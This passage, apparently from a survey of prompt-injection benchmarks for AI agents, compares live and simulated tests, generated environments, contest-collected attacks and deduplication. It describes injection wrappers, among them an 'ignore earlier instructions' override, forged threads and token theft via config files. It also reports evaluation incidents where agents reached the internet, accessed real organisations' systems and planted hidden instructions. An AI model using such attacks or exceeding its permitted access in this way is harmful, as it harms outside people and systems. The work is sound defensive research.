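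Placing the token theft in the description never worked on GitHub or GitLab but always worked on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face trusts the description as much as the configuration file, but they did not test this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves and adapted the scenarios to each platform, so the results may not apply to the platforms' own products. Still, the results show that one live system is a poor proxy for all the others, so a simulator that matched GitHub perfectly could still give wrong results for Hugging Face.

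A more informative experiment would add features of the live setup to a simulator one at a time. Researchers could start with a mock shell, add a fake credential in the usual place, then add the sandbox, and finally run the case live. If the fake credential alone made the simulated verdicts match the live ones, later tests could use the improved simulator and far fewer resources. None of the three projects ran this experiment.

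### The cost of using services that change

A result from a live system can stop being reproducible when a company updates its service. Isbarov and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the affected companies before publishing, so any of their attacks may have stopped working since then. Saving the test's code does not preserve the result, because the outcome also depends on GitHub, the current version of the agent and the model behind it. With a stored inbox, researchers can at least rerun the same environment years later.

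Live tests are also slow. Setting up a repository typically takes one to two minutes per run, which limits how often researchers can repeat a case. On GitHub, every attack succeeded in either all five runs or none, but five failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 43.4%. To test whether exact wording mattered, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two payloads for each location. All the paraphrases in the configuration file succeeded and all those in the description failed, though the test covered only one model and one workflow.

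GitInject therefore has an offline mode for developing payloads. It reconstructs the prompt that the agent would receive and sends it directly to the model, which takes less than five seconds per attempt. The researchers then try promising payloads on the live system. The offline stage covers only the prompt, so it would not reveal an attack that depends on a credential left on the runner.

Some attacks are unsuitable for live testing. Isbarov and colleagues describe one in which an attacker repeatedly submits forbidden material so that an AI provider suspends a project's access. They did not try it, because the material might have been illegal to create or send.

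### Protecting people outside the test

Hostile content on a live service can reach people outside the experiment. GitInject's repositories and LivePI's online tutorials were public during the tests, so other people's agents could have read them. Both teams deleted the material afterwards. They also directed the attacks at accounts they controlled, and LivePI's money transfers were for tiny sums from a wallet with a limited balance.

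The agent under test can cause harm too, even when its designers believe they have isolated it. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026), the tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but one was misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs. Six runs were affected, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

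The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. AISI (2026) reported that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute says that the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no resulting harm.

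Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute deliberately gave these agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure their full abilities. The agents had not escaped from a sandbox. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it happened. Some agents planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, so the test produced indirect prompt injections on the live internet.

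Both incidents involved tests of hacking, where agents have more reason to attack other systems than they would while summarising email. Injection tests still give an agent working tools and hostile instructions, and an attack succeeds when the agent obeys those instructions. Testers can reduce the danger by blocking connections the task does not need, using credentials that work only on test accounts, and watching the agent's actions during the run. A mail agent, for example, needs to reach only its mail server and its model provider, and the server can block messages to addresses outside the test.

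## Generating test environments and messages with language models

Live tests are slow and can harm outsiders, so much agent testing will probably remain simulated. Simulations also take a lot of work, which is one reason AgentDojo has only four environments. Some researchers now use language models to generate test material in bulk, including emails, the software that stores them and the programs that score each run.

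### Templates with slots

The simplest way to produce many test emails is to write one and leave slots in it. In an email from a supplier about an unpaid invoice, the slots might be the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. Twenty names, ten amounts and twelve dates give 2,400 emails. They all have the same tone, layout and sentence order, and the payload is in the same place. An agent that obeys the payload in one email will probably obey it in the others.

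Extra emails from the same template add little information when their outcomes are strongly correlated. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 emails, 200 from each of five templates, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.9. The design effect, used earlier for cases that share a task, is then 1 + 199 × 0.9 = 180.1, so the 1,000 emails provide as much information as about 5.6 independent ones. Another 1,000 emails from the same templates would add almost nothing, whereas 200 emails from a sixth template would raise the figure to about 6.7.

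Templates are still useful for controlled comparisons, such as testing whether an agent trusts a well-known company more than an invented one. For variety, researchers need different situations. AppWorld, a test of personal-assistant agents, has several variants of each scenario, so *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 AppWorld tasks, each from a different scenario.

### From a seed task to a working environment

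Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, use language models to generate whole environments. They start with user requests from two existing collections, ToolACE and API-Bank. GPT-4.1 does most of the writing, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini inspects the environments and writes the scoring checks. The process has seven steps:

1. **Infer a domain.** The model reads a seed request and names a system in which someone might make it, such as an electronic health record system.
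2. **Write the state and rules.** It lists what the system stores, what users may do and which operations the system needs. The health record system stores patients, medical records and providers, and patients can view only their own records.
3. **Write the program.** The model turns this description into Python code, with a function for each tool.
4. **Test the program.** One agent calls the tools with valid and invalid inputs. Another compares the data before and after each call with the code and the rules. The researchers discard environments in which too few calls pass.
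5. **Create starting data and a task.** The model fills the system with linked records, then writes a user request that requires the agent to look something up and change something.
6. **Find a place for the payload.** The model looks for text fields that a tool can change and that the agent will read during the task.
7. **Write the checks.** It splits the user's task and the attacker's goal into conditions and writes a function to test each condition on the final data.

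The language model's work ends before the test begins, so the finished environment is as repeatable as AgentDojo's.

Step 6 starts with fields that can hold free text, such as comments and notes, and excludes identifiers and dates. The model uses the code to identify which tools can write to each field and which return its contents. An agent then performs the user's task without an attack, and the researchers keep only the fields it read. The payload goes at the end of the existing text, so the original information remains.

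Because of the checks in step 7, the attack success rate (ASR) differs slightly from the usual one. Each run's score is the share of conditions that hold at the end, so an attack that achieves half of its conditions can count as half a success.

Generating an environment costs about $0.59, including $0.46 for the inspection in step 4. Each user scenario adds about $0.03, and each attack adds about $0.05.

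The process produced 191 valid environments, which Mou and colleagues divided into 140 candidates for training and 51 for testing. They then removed more than half because those environments had no suitable place for an injection payload, leaving 60 for training and 28 for testing. The test environments have 512 tools and 87 user tasks, averaging 15.56 steps per task. Under the task-writing instructions, each task should involve some reading followed by one change, so most of these steps are presumably look-ups.

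### The effect of the payload's wrapper

ToolHazard presents the attacker's request in six fixed ways, called wrappers. The table gives the ASR in percent for each wrapper against three models from 2025 and early 2026:

| Wrapper | How it presents the request | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | An order to ignore earlier instructions | 1.18 | 3.53 | 1.18 |
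| Important template | A message from the user about something to do first | 51.49 | 23.06 | 73.33 |
| Multi-turn | An imitation conversation in which the agent has paused its task | 33.43 | 24.19 | 73.33 |
| Decision hijacking | A new rule for judging whether the task has succeeded | 44.82 | 36.28 | 75.00 |
| Reasoning criteria | An unmet requirement attached to the record | 44.96 | 63.20 | 40.00 |
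| Tool selection | A message from the user with a ready-made tool call | 59.14 | 32.56 | 73.33 |

Changing only the wrapper raised GPT-5's rate from 1.18% to 59.14%. A benchmark that used only the first wrapper would have made all three models look almost immune. The wrapper also changed the models' order, as GPT-5 was more vulnerable than Gemini 3.1 Pro to the tool-selection wrapper but less vulnerable to the reasoning-criteria one.

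Mou and colleagues conclude that leading models remain highly vulnerable, but their instructions for writing attacker goals require an unrelated change to the data, not necessarily a harmful one. In one published example, the payload is an instruction to add a department to a hospital's records. A model might follow this instruction and still refuse to send money to a stranger. This may help explain why attacks succeeded so often against GPT-5 when AgentDojo's stock template almost never worked against GPT-5-mini on AgentDyn, although the models and agent software also differed.

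ToolHazard also varied the payload's position, using the tool-selection wrapper throughout. The ASR was higher when the agent met the payload early in its task, and when the payload was in one of the last fields of a tool output. The second result agrees with what Debenedetti and colleagues found on AgentDojo. ToolHazard normally chooses early reads and late fields, so its main results assume a well-placed payload. It finds these places by observing the agent do the task first, which a stranger sending an email could not do.

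Attacks also succeeded substantially more often when the tools returned free text than when they returned the same content as JSON or YAML, two structured formats. The researchers suggest this is because the structure marks where the data begin and end. The output format an environment generator uses therefore affects the ASR.

Three master's students in computer science checked the test environments and 92 candidate tasks. They found that all 28 environments matched their descriptions and judged more than 99% of the tasks solvable. For one run of each task, the generated checks agreed with the students' own judgement of the final data in more than 95% of cases. The researchers removed invalid or ambiguous cases, which left 87 tasks. This is good evidence that the software and scoring work. The students were not asked whether the records resembled real ones, so the validation does not show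 that the content is realistic.

### Converting existing benchmarks

Developers have already built many detailed environments to measure how well agents work. MetaPI, the tool by Wang and colleagues, adds injection attacks to such environments, including AppWorld, VitaBench (a customer-service test) and Terminal-Bench (in which agents work at a command line).

MetaPI first records an agent doing a task without an attack. A language model then identifies the changes the task requires and the information each change depends on. If the task is to pay an invoice, for example, the payment is a required change, and the agent needs to read the invoice but not a newsletter listed beside it. MetaPI also splits each tool output by owner, since a single inbox search can return emails from several people.

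Which attacks are allowed depends on who the owner is. The newsletter's sender is a bystander with no role in the task, so any malicious goal counts as an attack. The supplier is a participant, whose email is supposed to influence the payment. In MetaPI, an attack by a participant counts only if its goal goes beyond what that person may decide. In one of the paper's examples, job candidates may describe their skills in a CV, but they may not order the recruiter's agent to hire them.

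Each attack must then pass three checks. The attacker must be able to change the chosen text without breaking the tool output, the goal must be harmful, and the success condition must be clear and not already met in the run without an attack. Another language model writes the payload and revises it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 12 rounds.

Starting from 150 tasks, MetaPI produced 183 attacks on 107 of them, at a cost of $0.32 to $0.39 per attack. The table gives the ASR and, after the slash, the utility without an attack, both in percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the agent in every row:

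| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
| Spotlighting | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
| PromptArmor | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 | 35.6 / 82.2 |
| Melon | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 | 26.7 / 66.7 |

PromptArmor, which had reduced the ASR to below 1% in its developers' tests on AgentDojo, gave little protection here. CaMeL had an ASR of 0% on the two benchmarks where it could run, but many of its runs never reached the payload, and its utility was 33.7% on AppWorld and 0% on Terminal-Bench. An attack counts as successful when the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call fails, so these rates are closer to WASP's measure of how often agents start to obey an attack than to its measure of how often attacks are completed.

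On AppWorld, attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than attacks that asked for an extra action. This fits the results of Gong and colleagues on near-target injections. A generator that produces only unrelated requests, as ToolHazard does, leaves out the more successful type of attack.

MetaPI's payload delivery is less realistic than the environments it borrows. In these experiments, it inserted the payload into the text a tool returned and left the stored record unchanged. It did this only once per run, so an agent that opened the same email again would find the payload gone. The developers also wrote a mode that changes the stored record but did not use it for their results.

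### Copying well-known applications

A third approach is to build copies of the services that agents use. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 across 14 areas of work, including versions of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. They copied the names, descriptions, inputs and reply formats of the tools that connect agents to the real services. The copied tools run on isolated systems that researchers can reset to any starting state.

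Given an invented person, a language model fills the accounts with matching data, such as email threads that suit the person's job. Experts derived the attackers' goals from company policies, regulations and common uses, then wrote a program to check each one. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, including 1,998 indirect attacks on an innocent user. The project took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, and language model use cost another $120,000.

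An automated attacker had up to ten attempts to write each attack. The researchers kept only the attacks that succeeded against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and then ran them on other agents. The attack success rate (ASR) for indirect attacks ranged from 17.7% for GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw to 55.7% for Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent software.

These totals include attacks in tool descriptions and in skills, which are instruction files that an agent can load. Attacks placed only in the environment, such as in an email, succeeded less often, 26.7% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

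Chen and colleagues conclude that the software around a model largely determines its security. Part of their evidence is that indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in the Agents SDK and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. However, the attacks were selected because they beat an agent in the Agents SDK, so some may exploit features that OpenClaw lacks. Attacks selected against OpenClaw might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

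The three approaches differ mainly in who builds the environment and how they decide where an attacker can write:

| | ToolHazard | MetaPI | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of the environments | A language model | Developers of earlier benchmarks | The research team |
| Test environments | 28 | Taken from three benchmarks | More than 50 |
| Indirect attacks | 87 tasks with six wrappers each | 183 | 1,998 |
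| Where a payload can go | Any text field that a tool can change and the agent reads | Text that the attacker owns or controls | Places that outsiders can reach |

ToolHazard is the easiest to expand into new areas, but only those its seed requests cover. MetaPI can use new benchmarks as they appear, though each needs an adapter. DTap's copies are closest to the services people use. But matching tools can still produce different results, as in the GitInject comparison, where credentials and sandboxes were missing.

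### Checking a supplier's email thread

Suppose researchers want to generate a test about a bakery that buys boxes from a supplier. The user asks the agent to pay the supplier's July invoice and reply with the payment date. A language model first writes a short record stating that the bakery ordered 400 boxes at £1.20 each, that they arrived on 12 July, and that £480 is due by 31 July. The model then uses this record to write the quote, the bakery's order, a delivery notice, the invoice and a reminder.

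Researchers should check that an agent can complete each generated task when there is no attack. For example, the language model might have put a supplier's account number in an attachment that the mail tool cannot open. No agent could then pay the supplier, and every attack that depended on the payment would fail. Running a known solution would reveal the fault. Researchers should also run the scoring program on the untouched starting data, where it must report failure. If the generated bank history already contains the payment, an agent that does nothing could pass that part of the test.

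Generated messages can contradict each other. For example, a payment reminder might ask for £460 when the invoice is for £480. A careful agent would stop and ask the user, and the benchmark would wrongly mark it as having failed. A program can check amounts, dates and account numbers against the original record. Other contradictions, such as a supplier thanking a bakery for a payment the bakery hasn't made, need a human or a language model to read the thread. ToolHazard's instructions require valid links between records, but these don't prevent contradictions in the text of an email.

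The researchers need to repeat this check after adding the payload. MetaPI confirms that the altered tool output still has a valid structure and contains the values needed for the task. A check like this would have caught the AgentDojo attack that overwrote the user's bill.

**Could an outsider have put the payload there?** The supplier can put anything in its own emails but cannot edit the bakery's sent mail or accounts. ToolHazard assumes that the attacker has the same tools as the agent, so the payload could be in a note in the bakery's accounts. One of its published examples puts the payload in a patient's medical history, which few strangers could edit. DTap's rules are stricter. They allow payloads in emails and public Slack messages but not in a company's internal ticketing system.

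Quoted text needs more care because the supplier can invent a message from the bakery and quote it below its own email, even though it cannot add that message to the bakery's sent folder. In one DTap attack, a forged thread makes it look as if the user has already agreed to a payment. To make such a test fair, researchers should generate a sent folder without the invented reply, so that a suspicious agent can discover the forgery.

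MetaPI's rule does not count a supplier raising its invoice to £580 as an injection, because the supplier is changing its own data. It does count a payload that makes the agent send the supplier its competitors' quotes. The rule keeps ordinary business disagreements out of the attack success rate, but it also excludes deliberate overcharging. A company worried about false invoices would need separate tests for them.

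### Training agents on generated attacks

Generated environments can also provide training data. Mou and colleagues created 1,800 candidate attacks in their 60 training environments, kept 1,040 after filtering, and used those to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The models first learned from successful runs without attacks. They then trained in environments containing attacks, with a reward for completing the user's task and a penalty for completing the attacker's.

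The researchers tested the models on ToolHazard's own benchmark and on AgentDojo, whose environments come from a different team. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models the same two stages of training in environments without attacks. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the user tasks completed on AgentDojo:

| Model | Training environments | ASR on ToolHazard | ASR on AgentDojo | User tasks on AgentDojo |
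|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 25.05 | 14.23 | 30.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | Without attacks | 32.41 | 13.07 | 40.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | With attacks | 22.76 | 7.17 | 41.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 36.10 | 29.16 | 43.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without attacks | 19.27 | 27.08 | 46.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | With attacks | 18.06 | 18.34 | 52.08 |

On AgentDojo, training with attacks lowered both models' attack success rates well below those reached by training without attacks. It also slightly increased the number of user tasks they completed, so they had not simply learned to refuse. This suggests that the models learned something that applies outside ToolHazard's environments.

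The models may have partly learned the style of the attack. ToolHazard's important-template wrapper closely resembles AgentDojo's stock attack, with a similar opening tag and the same claim to come from the user. The paper does not name the attack used in its AgentDojo test. If it was the stock attack, the models had already been trained against a very similar one.

A further experiment tested the larger model on three wrappers left out of its training. The ASR was 37.19% for the original model, 28.75% after training without attacks and 26.92% after training with the other three wrappers. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on ordinary tool use. The remaining 1.83 points are weak evidence that the model can resist unfamiliar attacks, because two of the three held-out wrappers began with the same tag as one of the wrappers used in training.

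### Does one generator give everything the same style?

If a single language model writes every email, the emails may contain different facts but share the same phrasing, structure and assumptions. Even with hundreds of generated companies, the benchmark would then have some of the weaknesses of a benchmark built from a template. Agents and detectors trained on these emails could learn to recognise the model's writing patterns instead of attacks.

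ToolHazard shows some signs of repetition in its generated data. Its instructions for creating data give "Alice Chan" as an example of a realistic name, and a user with that name appears in one of the published attacks. More than half of the 28 test environments concern health or fitness, including hospital billing, sleep tracking and physical therapy. The training and test lists both include an online product review environment with the same name, although the researchers describe the two sets as disjoint. The programs behind that name may differ, but the overlap suggests that the generator reuses ideas.

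Other regularities come from the instructions given to the model. ToolHazard's tasks all involve looking something up and then making a change, its payloads come at the end of a text field, and its attacker goals are unrelated to the user's request. An agent could do well by ignoring any unrelated request at the end of a note, but this would not help against a false price in the middle of an invoice. Using several language models with the same instructions would vary the wording but leave these patterns in place.

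The AgentDojo results are the best evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that Qwen3-8B learned only GPT-4.1's habits. If it had, training with attacks should have helped most on ToolHazard's own benchmark. Compared with training without attacks, it lowered the attack success rate by only 1.2 points there and by 8.7 points on AgentDojo. But the smaller model showed the opposite pattern, with the rate falling by 9.7 points on ToolHazard and 5.9 on AgentDojo. The similar wrappers could also account for some of the benefit on AgentDojo.

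DTap's attacks were selected because they beat an agent such as GPT-5.1, yet the highest indirect attack success rate was against Gemini 3 Pro, a model from another company. The attacks evidently exploit weaknesses that models from different developers share. They may still lack variety, because a single successful style could work on many models.

The choice of generator can also change the ASR for reasons unrelated to style. When Wang and colleagues used different models to write MetaPI's payloads for AppWorld, the ASR was at least 50% with DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, but 29% with a GPT model. They attribute the lower figure to the GPT model's refusals to write payloads. Such refusals would make the tested agents look safer than they are. MetaPI's main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the attacker and, wherever a language model judged whether an attack had succeeded,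 the judge, so any blind spot in that model could affect all three.

In a direct test, two unrelated language models would generate the same scenarios from the same instructions. Researchers could train a detector on one model's texts and test it on the other's, much as Fomin did with whole datasets. A drop in performance would show how much the detector relied on the first model's style. Repeating the experiment with a single language model and new instructions would measure the effect of the instructions. None of the three projects reports either experiment.

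## Collecting attacks from people, removing duplicates and holding data back

Attacks written by one language model or one research team tend to resemble one another. A public contest with a cash prize collects attacks from hundreds of people with different ideas. The results of two large contests held between December 2024 and April 2025 show what people can add to a benchmark and how easily a large collection can fill up with the same few tricks.

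### An email assistant under attack

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each participant wrote the subject and body of one email, which the contest software placed in a mock mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. The attacker won if the assistant sent a particular word to a particular address. At the hardest level, the assistant had to send a profit forecast found in another email.

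The participants knew which defences they faced and could try again without penalty. After each attempt they learned how far their email had got, which a stranger attacking a real mailbox would rarely find out. However, the participants could not see the assistant's replies or its system prompt.

A program judged the entries. It checked whether the email had reached the model, whether a defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the mail tool with the right address and text. The table gives approximate figures for the first phase, in which people made 370,724 submissions:

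| Stage reached | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the mail tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Right address and text | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 entries at the bottom of the first column won, which is less than 1% of submissions. Emails that the defences flagged were over four times as likely as unflagged ones to make the assistant call the tool, so wording that worked on the assistant also tended to trigger the detectors. Part of the difference may instead come from levels that had no detector, only a defence that marks emails as untrusted. All entries at those levels count as not flagged, and at most of them attacks almost never worked on Phi-3, one of the two models in the contest, perhaps because the marking made the emails hard for it to process.

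Over both phases, participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 unique prompts. About 29,000 of these made the assistant call the tool. Some prompts were not attacks, because participants also sent harmless emails to see how the defences reacted. A language model labelled about 12,000 prompts as containing no injection and another 38,000 as unclear.

The successful entries include styles that fixed templates lack. One is written as a note from a harassed colleague who needs a forgotten email sent at once and offers pizza and beer in return. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks on other models, GPT-4o called the tool in 58.0% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47.0% and GPT-5 in 22.8%. Meta-SecAlign, which had an ASR below 5% on older benchmarks, reached 32.0%. The attacks use varied methods of persuasion, but nearly all are attempts to get the assistant to send the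 same short email, so they are a poor guide to how an agent would handle a false invoice.

### Invented inboxes and real correspondence

In the contest, the assistant read either two or ten emails at a time, all synthetic and written around one invented person. One mailbox belongs to a Professor Smith, whose correspondents invite him to speak at an Egyptology conference, review a paper and curate an exhibition. These emails contain real requests, which AgentDojo's emails mostly lack, but the published examples are all courteous, complete and about Egyptology.

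To test the defences on messier mail, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran them on 1,000 emails from Enron employees, which regulators had published while investigating the American energy company. These emails are much longer than the synthetic ones and include forwarded threads, signatures and replies typed between quoted lines. A language-model judge that had flagged none of the harmless synthetic emails flagged 5.0% of the Enron emails. With every defence switched on, the share rose to 10.0%, or about five false alarms a day for someone who receives 50 emails daily.

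The people who wrote the Enron emails never agreed to their use as test material. The emails are also more than twenty years old, so they have little in common with a present-day inbox full of login codes, delivery updates and links to shared documents. Because they have been public for so long, many language models have probably trained on them. A detector might recognise the style of an Enron email and pass it as harmless, which would make its measured false-alarm rate too low. An agent might recognise the company's name and infer that it was being tested.

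A company could avoid the last two problems by testing an agent on its own recent mail and publishing only the rates. OpenAI did something similar when it built simulations from de-identified ChatGPT conversations. This would reduce the privacy problem but not eliminate it, and nobody outside the company could check the result.

### From 1.8 million attempts to 4,700 attacks

The security firm Gray Swan ran a broader contest in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 handwritten scenarios with simulated tools. Participants could attack an agent directly, by typing to it, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in data it would read, such as a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions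 and direct ones in 5.7%.

The unit matters here. The overall attack success rate was 12.7% per session, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%.

AI systems judged the entries first, and experts from government AI institutes ruled on appeals. Participants had good reason to appeal wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so the count of successes may be somewhat high. The organisers therefore filtered the entries with a stricter language-model judge, then took up to five attacks for each combination of scenario and model. The resulting 4,700 attacks make up the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark.

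Because these attacks had all worked against earlier models, a model's score on the benchmark measures how well it resists proven attacks, not how often an ordinary attack would succeed. In the first results, from 2025, most of the 19 models tested broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

The contest's prizes depended partly on the number of successful attacks, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked. The organisers found groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One template, with a slot for the harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini 1.5 Flash alone, it could have added about 25 attacks to the total.

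### Counting attacks and counting techniques

The 208,095 unique prompts in Microsoft's collection are unique only as strings of text, so changing one comma in a prompt would make it count as a new one. Abdelnabi and colleagues also grouped the prompts by the words they contain. One method produced 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts that fitted none of them, which the researchers take as evidence of variety. However, this method would put two emails that use the same trick in different words into different groups or into none. GPT-5.4 instead sorted the successful attacks of the second phase by strategy, which produced 12 families, such as impersonating an authority or forging a summary. People have not checked those families, and the prompts in the full collection are not labelled by family.

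Even a count of techniques can mislead if one of them dominates. Ecologists, who have the same difficulty when they count species, often use an effective number:

effective number of techniques = 1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Each *p* is the share of attacks that use one technique. Suppose a collection of 1,000 attacks has 900 that claim the user's task is already finished, and ten from each of ten other techniques. It contains eleven techniques, but the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²), or about 1.2. If the attacks were spread evenly, it would be 11. The result still depends on how the researchers divide attacks into techniques.

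### Training on the larger pile

Duplicates also matter when developers train on the attacks they collect. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it for those that work. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice cases from AgentDyn and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

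The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to resist each collection and tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest ASR across the three attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other.

They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded runs where nobody attacked it. The table also includes the researchers' own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red. It gives the highest ASR in percent for each trained model, with the number of training attacks in brackets:

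| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewards | 27.5 (4,282) | 47.5 (7,132) | 20.0 (8,299) |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0 (4,282) | 12.5 (7,132) | 2.5 (8,299) |
| Llama, rewards | 25.0 (1,671) | 27.5 (1,783) | 10.0 (2,112) |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0 (1,671) | 20.0 (1,783) | 5.0 (2,112) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows. Each case is worth 2.5 points, so the two tools differ by eight cases in the first row and by one or two in the others. Almost all the evidence that the larger collection did harm therefore comes from the first row, and it is safer to conclude that thousands of extra attacks gave no visible benefit. The low rates in the imitation rows also need careful interpretation, because imitation training made the models less capable. Llama's benign utility fell from 40.21% to 15.46% after imitation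 training on RL-Hammer's attacks.

He and colleagues suspect that both tools found a few tricks that worked and kept repeating them. The tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording or by how unpredictable the text is. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE-Red rewards new techniques instead. After each successful attack, a language model describes how the text diverts the agent and leaves out details such as names and account numbers. A program converts the descriptions to vectors and looks for 32 basic techniques that, alone or combined, can account for them. Another language model then grades how completely the known techniques explain each new attack, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

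reward for novelty = success × (1 − explained share)

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. An attack that works through a known trick earns almost nothing extra, however original its wording, and neither does a strange text that fails. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds its list of techniques, so a new trick soon stops earning the reward.

The researchers measured coverage by grading how well each tool's techniques explained a set of attacks that none of the tools had produced. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest, yet it also gave the lowest ASR in all four rows of the table, so size is not a disadvantage if the attacks differ.

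The experiment cannot show that variety alone made the difference, because the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled their cases. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. Simple attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen in all 40 cases, so the rates are high by design. Still, other researchers also think attack tools should look for variety. *AutoPI* (2026) uses a taxonomy of attacks to steer an automated attacker away from copies of its earlier successes.

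### One attempt and fifteen

Repeated attempts raise a similar question, because fifteen tries at the same agent may not be fifteen different chances. Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test compares with 0.2% for a single attempt, according to figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that Schneier on Security quotes. Independent attempts would give

1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 3.0%.

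Rounding does not explain the gap. A true single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would still give 2.2%.

A likelier explanation, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, is that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Once an attacker has broken a scenario, further successes there add nothing to the fifteen-attempt rate. The table shows this for a hypothetical test with 100 scenarios. The average single-attempt rate is 0.2% in every row:

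| Where attacks can succeed | Success within fifteen attempts, averaged over all scenarios |
|---|---|
| All 100 scenarios, 0.2% per attempt | 3.0% |
| Four scenarios, 5% per attempt | 2.1% |
| Two scenarios, 10% per attempt | 1.6% |
| One scenario, 20% per attempt | 1.0% |

Anthropic's 2.0% would fit a test in which three or four scenarios in every hundred were moderately weak and the rest were secure. Knowing which scenarios were weak would be more useful than knowing the average, since a company could keep its agent out of those situations or add a check there. But the two published averages aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because fifteen rewordings of one failed trick would also succeed less often than fifteen independent attempts.

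The gap is wider in an older result. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Evidently, all hundred attempts failed in more than a third of the cases. The test was probably the ART benchmark, which has its own section in Anthropic's system card for the model, so these figures should not be compared with those for Opus 5 to measure progress.

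Fifteen attempts may also be far too few to represent a determined attacker. In the first phase of Microsoft's contest, teams that beat the text classifier had needed an average of 89 earlier submissions, and those that beat the language-model judge had needed 506. A few very persistent teams pull these averages up, but a test that stopped at fifteen attempts would still have recorded some teams that later succeeded as failures.

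### Private, rotating and dated test sets

A contest's attacks become less useful as a test once developers can train on them. Abdelnabi and colleagues published everything except one proprietary classifier, for which they released the outputs. This lets anyone rerun their analysis, but also train a detector on the attacks. They suggest splitting the data by team and by phase to keep near-copies of one person's attack from appearing in both the training and test sets. Fomin applies the same idea to entire sources by leaving out a whole dataset.

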